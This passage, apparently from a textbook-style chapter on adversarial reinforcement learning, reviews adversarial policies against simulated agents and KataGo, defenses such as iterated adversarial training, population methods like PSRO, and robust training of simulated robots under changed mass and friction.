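To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by holding the runner's observation of it at a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the new blocker in 99% of episodes but lost to the original blocker in 78%. So the new blocker had been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the runner's falls, because limp opponents and opponents that moved at random won less than 1% of episodes.

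The rise from 47% to 86% proves that the runner and its original opponent were not an equilibrium pair, since the opponent could gain 39 percentage points by changing its policy. The rise doesn't measure the runner's exploitability, because the two roles are different and nobody knows how often a perfect runner would get past a perfect blocker.

Win rates are more informative in sumo wrestling between two humanoids, because the game is symmetric and an equilibrium wrestler would lose no more often than it won. One of the three wrestlers tested fell over in 88% of its matches while trying to tackle an opponent that knelt in the center of the ring. Against the other two wrestlers, the new opponents won 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than the best of the original agents did. For those two, an existing opponent gave a better lower bound on how often the wrestler can be beaten than the new one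 did.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the new blocker. The blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but a runner retrained only against this blocker no longer played well against the original one. Training against both worked better, although the original blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. When they repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the resulting blockers won at least as often as the first new blocker had. These blockers tripped the runner instead of confusing it, which suggests that the retraining had removed one weakness and left another.

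### A superhuman Go program

The wrestlers and runners were not very skilled, and a stronger player might be harder to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by self-play and looks ahead before each move. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

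The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker trained with 0.13% of KataGo's compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then attacked the protected version. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. With 4,096 search steps per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans, the unprotected program lost 97.3% of games to this attacker. More search helped somewhat, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million steps per move. Training the attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

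If each player takes each color equally often, an equilibrium player wins at least half its games. A 97.3% loss rate would therefore put KataGo's exploitability at 47 or more of a possible 50 percentage points. A failure to randomize can't explain this, because Go players take turns and see the whole board, so the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes.

However, exploitability is a crude measure in Go. No program can yet play perfectly, and a best response to any existing one would probably win nearly every game, so all programs would look about equally bad. The result is striking because the attacker is so weak that it loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. It also took far less computing power to train than KataGo did, and a Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's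 help.

The amateurs' success also suggests that KataGo is not Markov perfect. If an amateur can beat the attacker, the attacker probably passes through positions in which its opponent has a winning strategy. A Markov perfect player would win from every such position. KataGo plays excellently in the positions that self-play produces but makes gross mistakes in some that self-play rarely produces.

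### Three defenses

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defense in later versions of KataGo and tried two more. One was a repeated contest, in which they trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. They then attacked every defended program:

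| Defended program | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New trick that gains two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
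| The same | Ring, attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defense worked against the attacks it was built for. After nine rounds, the defended program beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. But a separately trained attacker won 81% of its games against the defended program, using less than 5% of that program's compute. It used a variation that a human would hardly notice, in which the attacker's stones inside the ring had a slightly different shape.

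The nine rounds also show that a failed attack can make a program look more robust than it is. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the programs they had trained to beat, but the attacker from round 9 beat all of those programs. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in local minima during training.

The vision transformer's failure suggests that the network's design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may settle into a local equilibrium and never explore the positions it misjudges.

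The nine rounds made the program harder to attack when it searched deeply. A separately trained attacker plateaued at a 4% win rate against it at 4,096 search steps, where the original KataGo had lost almost every game. But at 256 search steps, that attacker reached a win rate above 60% sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the original program. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute but finding new attacks took a lot. In their repeated contest, the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

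None of these players had trained against disturbance forces. A self-play opponent has roughly the same abilities as the player it faces, whereas Pinto and colleagues' adversary can only apply limited forces at a few points on the robot's body. That adversary has a much smaller range of strategies than a Go player, so it may be easier to train against thoroughly. The win rates therefore can't be applied to trained robots, but the studies show that long training and excellent results against familiar opponents are not evidence that a policy is close to equilibrium. The nine-round contest, which also failed, is the closest match to adversarial training because it too alternates between two players.

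### Populations of adversaries

Several adversaries may leave fewer gaps than one. The walking robot described earlier loses 1 from a push on the left and 5 from a push on the right. If an adversary is equally likely to settle on either direction, depending on its random starting point, a single adversary misses the worse push half the time. Five adversaries with separate starting points all miss it only about 3% of the time.

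The benefit depends on how the protagonist uses the population of adversaries. For example, the robot on its spot moves only if it pushes in the same direction as the adversary. Suppose one adversary always pushes left, another always pushes right, and each episode uses one of them with equal probability. A robot that pushes left with probability $x$ earns $4.74x$ against the first and $4.74(1-x)$ against the second, so it averages 2.37 whatever $x$ is. Training on the average therefore does not favor $x = 1/2$, even though that is the only stationary policy that guarantees an average of 2.37 whichever adversary the robot meets.

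A robot with memory would do better on average by working out which adversary it faces. As we saw, guessing once and then repeating the better push earns 4.29 against either adversary. But an adversary that knows this rule and can change direction would oppose every push after the first trip, and the robot would earn 0.45. Training against a population can therefore teach a robot to adapt to the members of that population without making it robust to a new opponent.

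The double oracle method, an alternative to plain averaging, keeps a set of policies for each player. It solves the matrix game in which each player picks one policy from its set, then adds to each set a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mix. If the best responses are exact, the exploitability of the mix goes to zero as these steps repeat. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) follow the same steps with best responses learned by neural networks, so each addition requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. In Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, PSRO was one of the elaborate algorithms that did no better than ordinary policy gradients.

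Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, try to improve a set of policies more with each policy they add. They measure how well the set represents the full game, using a measure they call population exploitability, and choose new policies that lower it. In several zero-sum games, their method reached lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO while adding significantly fewer policies.

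### Changing the mass and the friction

Pinto and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robots: a pendulum on a cart, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, and two walking or running robots called HalfCheetah and Walker2d. For each task, they trained 50 protagonists against an adversary and 50 without one, using the same policy gradient method (TRPO) and network size for both groups.

The simplest test had no disturbance at all. These are the average returns of the best policy from each group:

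| Task | Trained without an adversary | Trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 |

On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the adversary seems to have helped the protagonist learn the task itself, perhaps by pushing it into more varied situations. The equilibrium property can't explain these gains, because when nothing disturbs the robot, no policy can beat the best policy for the undisturbed task. Ordinary training must therefore have fallen short of the best possible return by at least 351 points on HalfCheetah and 436 on Walker2d.

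In the next test, Pinto and colleagues froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it, as in the attacks described above. The protagonists that had trained with an adversary did better than those that hadn't. They had practiced against similar adversaries, as Pinto and colleagues note. The test doesn't measure either group's exploitability, because the value of the game is unknown.

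The final experiments varied the pendulum's mass and the torso mass of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and separately varied the ground friction for those three robots. The adversarially trained policies kept more of their return in both tests. The ordinary policies lost a great deal of return when friction differed from its training value. When mass and friction changed together for Hopper and HalfCheetah, the adversarially trained policies did better for most combinations.

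### Newer methods on the same kinds of test

Wu and colleagues ran both tests in 2026 on four tasks, comparing their method RACER with several others. For the test with a new adversary, they froze each trained protagonist and kept optimizing an adversary against it. For the test with changed physics, they removed the adversary and averaged the return over a range of physical properties such as mass and friction. RACER builds on an existing method, QARL, which starts with an adversary that acts partly at random and makes it more rational as training goes on.

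| Task | QARL, new adversary | RACER, new adversary | QARL, changed physics | RACER, changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 253.5 | 299.9 | 213.6 | 263.5 |
| Hopper-Stand | 145.3 | 190.1 | 93.0 | 131.8 |
| Cheetah-Run | 292.9 | 310.1 | 232.9 | 240.8 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.3 | 498.5 | 295.1 | 301.5 |

The RACER scores for changed physics are from its best setting. RACER has the highest average in every column pair, but each number comes from only five training runs, whose results varied widely. On Hopper-Stand with a new adversary, RACER's standard deviation is 190.7, about as large as its average. With a new adversary, RACER's lead over the best rival is less than twice the standard error in all four tasks.

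The original method sometimes outperforms newer ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests against new adversaries, Pinto and colleagues' method scored higher in all four tasks than two later methods meant to improve on it. One of these adds random noise to the training updates, and the other strengthens the adversary on a schedule. On Cartpole-Balance, the original method scored 497.8, while the later methods scored 238.0 and 301.1. Wu and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, so different tuning might change the order.

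In every task, both methods did worse on average under changed physics than against an adversary that was supposed to represent the worst case.

### Two reasons for failure

A policy can fail under new conditions because it is far from an equilibrium of its training game, or because that game did not include those conditions. In the second case, even an exact equilibrium policy would have no performance guarantee.

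Suppose that the sled that weighs 1 kg in the simulator has a motor that can exert up to 10 newtons, and that the adversary can predict the motor command and add a force of up to 1 newton. A real sled of mass $m$ responds to the command $u$ as if the simulator had added the force $u/m - u$. At full power, this force stays within 1 newton only if $m$ is between about 0.91 and 1.11 kg. The adversary can therefore imitate any mass in this range, so the equilibrium policy's guarantee covers it. To imitate a sled of 1.25 kg, the adversary would need a force of up to 2 newtons.

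If a trained policy fails on the 1.25 kg sled, a tester can freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it with the original limit of 1 newton. If the return also collapses in this test, and a better policy could have resisted the new adversary, the trained policy was far from equilibrium. If the return stays high, the more likely explanation is that the limit was too low, and training a new protagonist with a limit of 2 newtons may help. Both explanations can be true of the same policy. It is also possible that no policy could control the heavier sled.

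When the adversary could have chosen a changed condition in the game, testing under that condition is a kind of attack, and the policy's worst-case value can't be higher than its return there. In Wu and colleagues' results, if the adversary could have chosen all the changed masses and frictions, then some of them did more harm than the newly trained adversary, so that adversary wasn't the worst case. Otherwise, the game had left some of them out.

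The second explanation looks likely for Cartpole-Balance. An ordinary policy with no adversary scores 498.5, and RACER scores the same against a new adversary, so the adversary's forces hardly matter. Changed physics reduced the average to about 300. Some of those conditions may have been too extreme for any policy.

Pinto and colleagues' tests also differ in whether the adversary could imitate the changed condition during training. Their adversary applies forces to the feet of Hopper and Walker2d. Changing the friction also changes the forces at the feet, so the adversary can imitate it if its force limit is high enough. A heavier torso changes how the whole body accelerates, which forces at the feet generally can't reproduce, however strong they are. Adversarial training also helped with the heavier torso, but no equilibrium of the training game guarantees that improvement.

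### Better than training without an adversary

A policy can be an improvement without being close to equilibrium. The robot on its spot has a worst-case value of 0.95 if it pushes left with probability 0.8, and 0 if it always pushes left. An engineer choosing between the two policies should take the first, although its worst-case value is 60% below the value of the game.

The experiments support the same view. The nine-round Go program has serious weaknesses, but with deep search it is harder to exploit than the original. Pinto and colleagues' robots did better than ordinary ones against new adversaries and under changed mass and friction, although nobody has shown that they were near an equilibrium. On three of Wu and colleagues' four tasks, RACER averaged a higher score under attack than an ordinary policy did without an attack. On Walker-Run, for instance, RACER scored 299.9 and the ordinary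 policy 260.9.

In that last comparison, the ordinary policy scored lower in calm conditions than the other policy did under attack, so it had not learned its task well. Part of the apparent gain in robustness may therefore come from better learning in general. Pinto and colleagues' baseline had the same problem on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. That baseline also trained without disturbances of any kind, so their experiments don't show whether a learned adversary works better than random pushes or than training on a range of masses.
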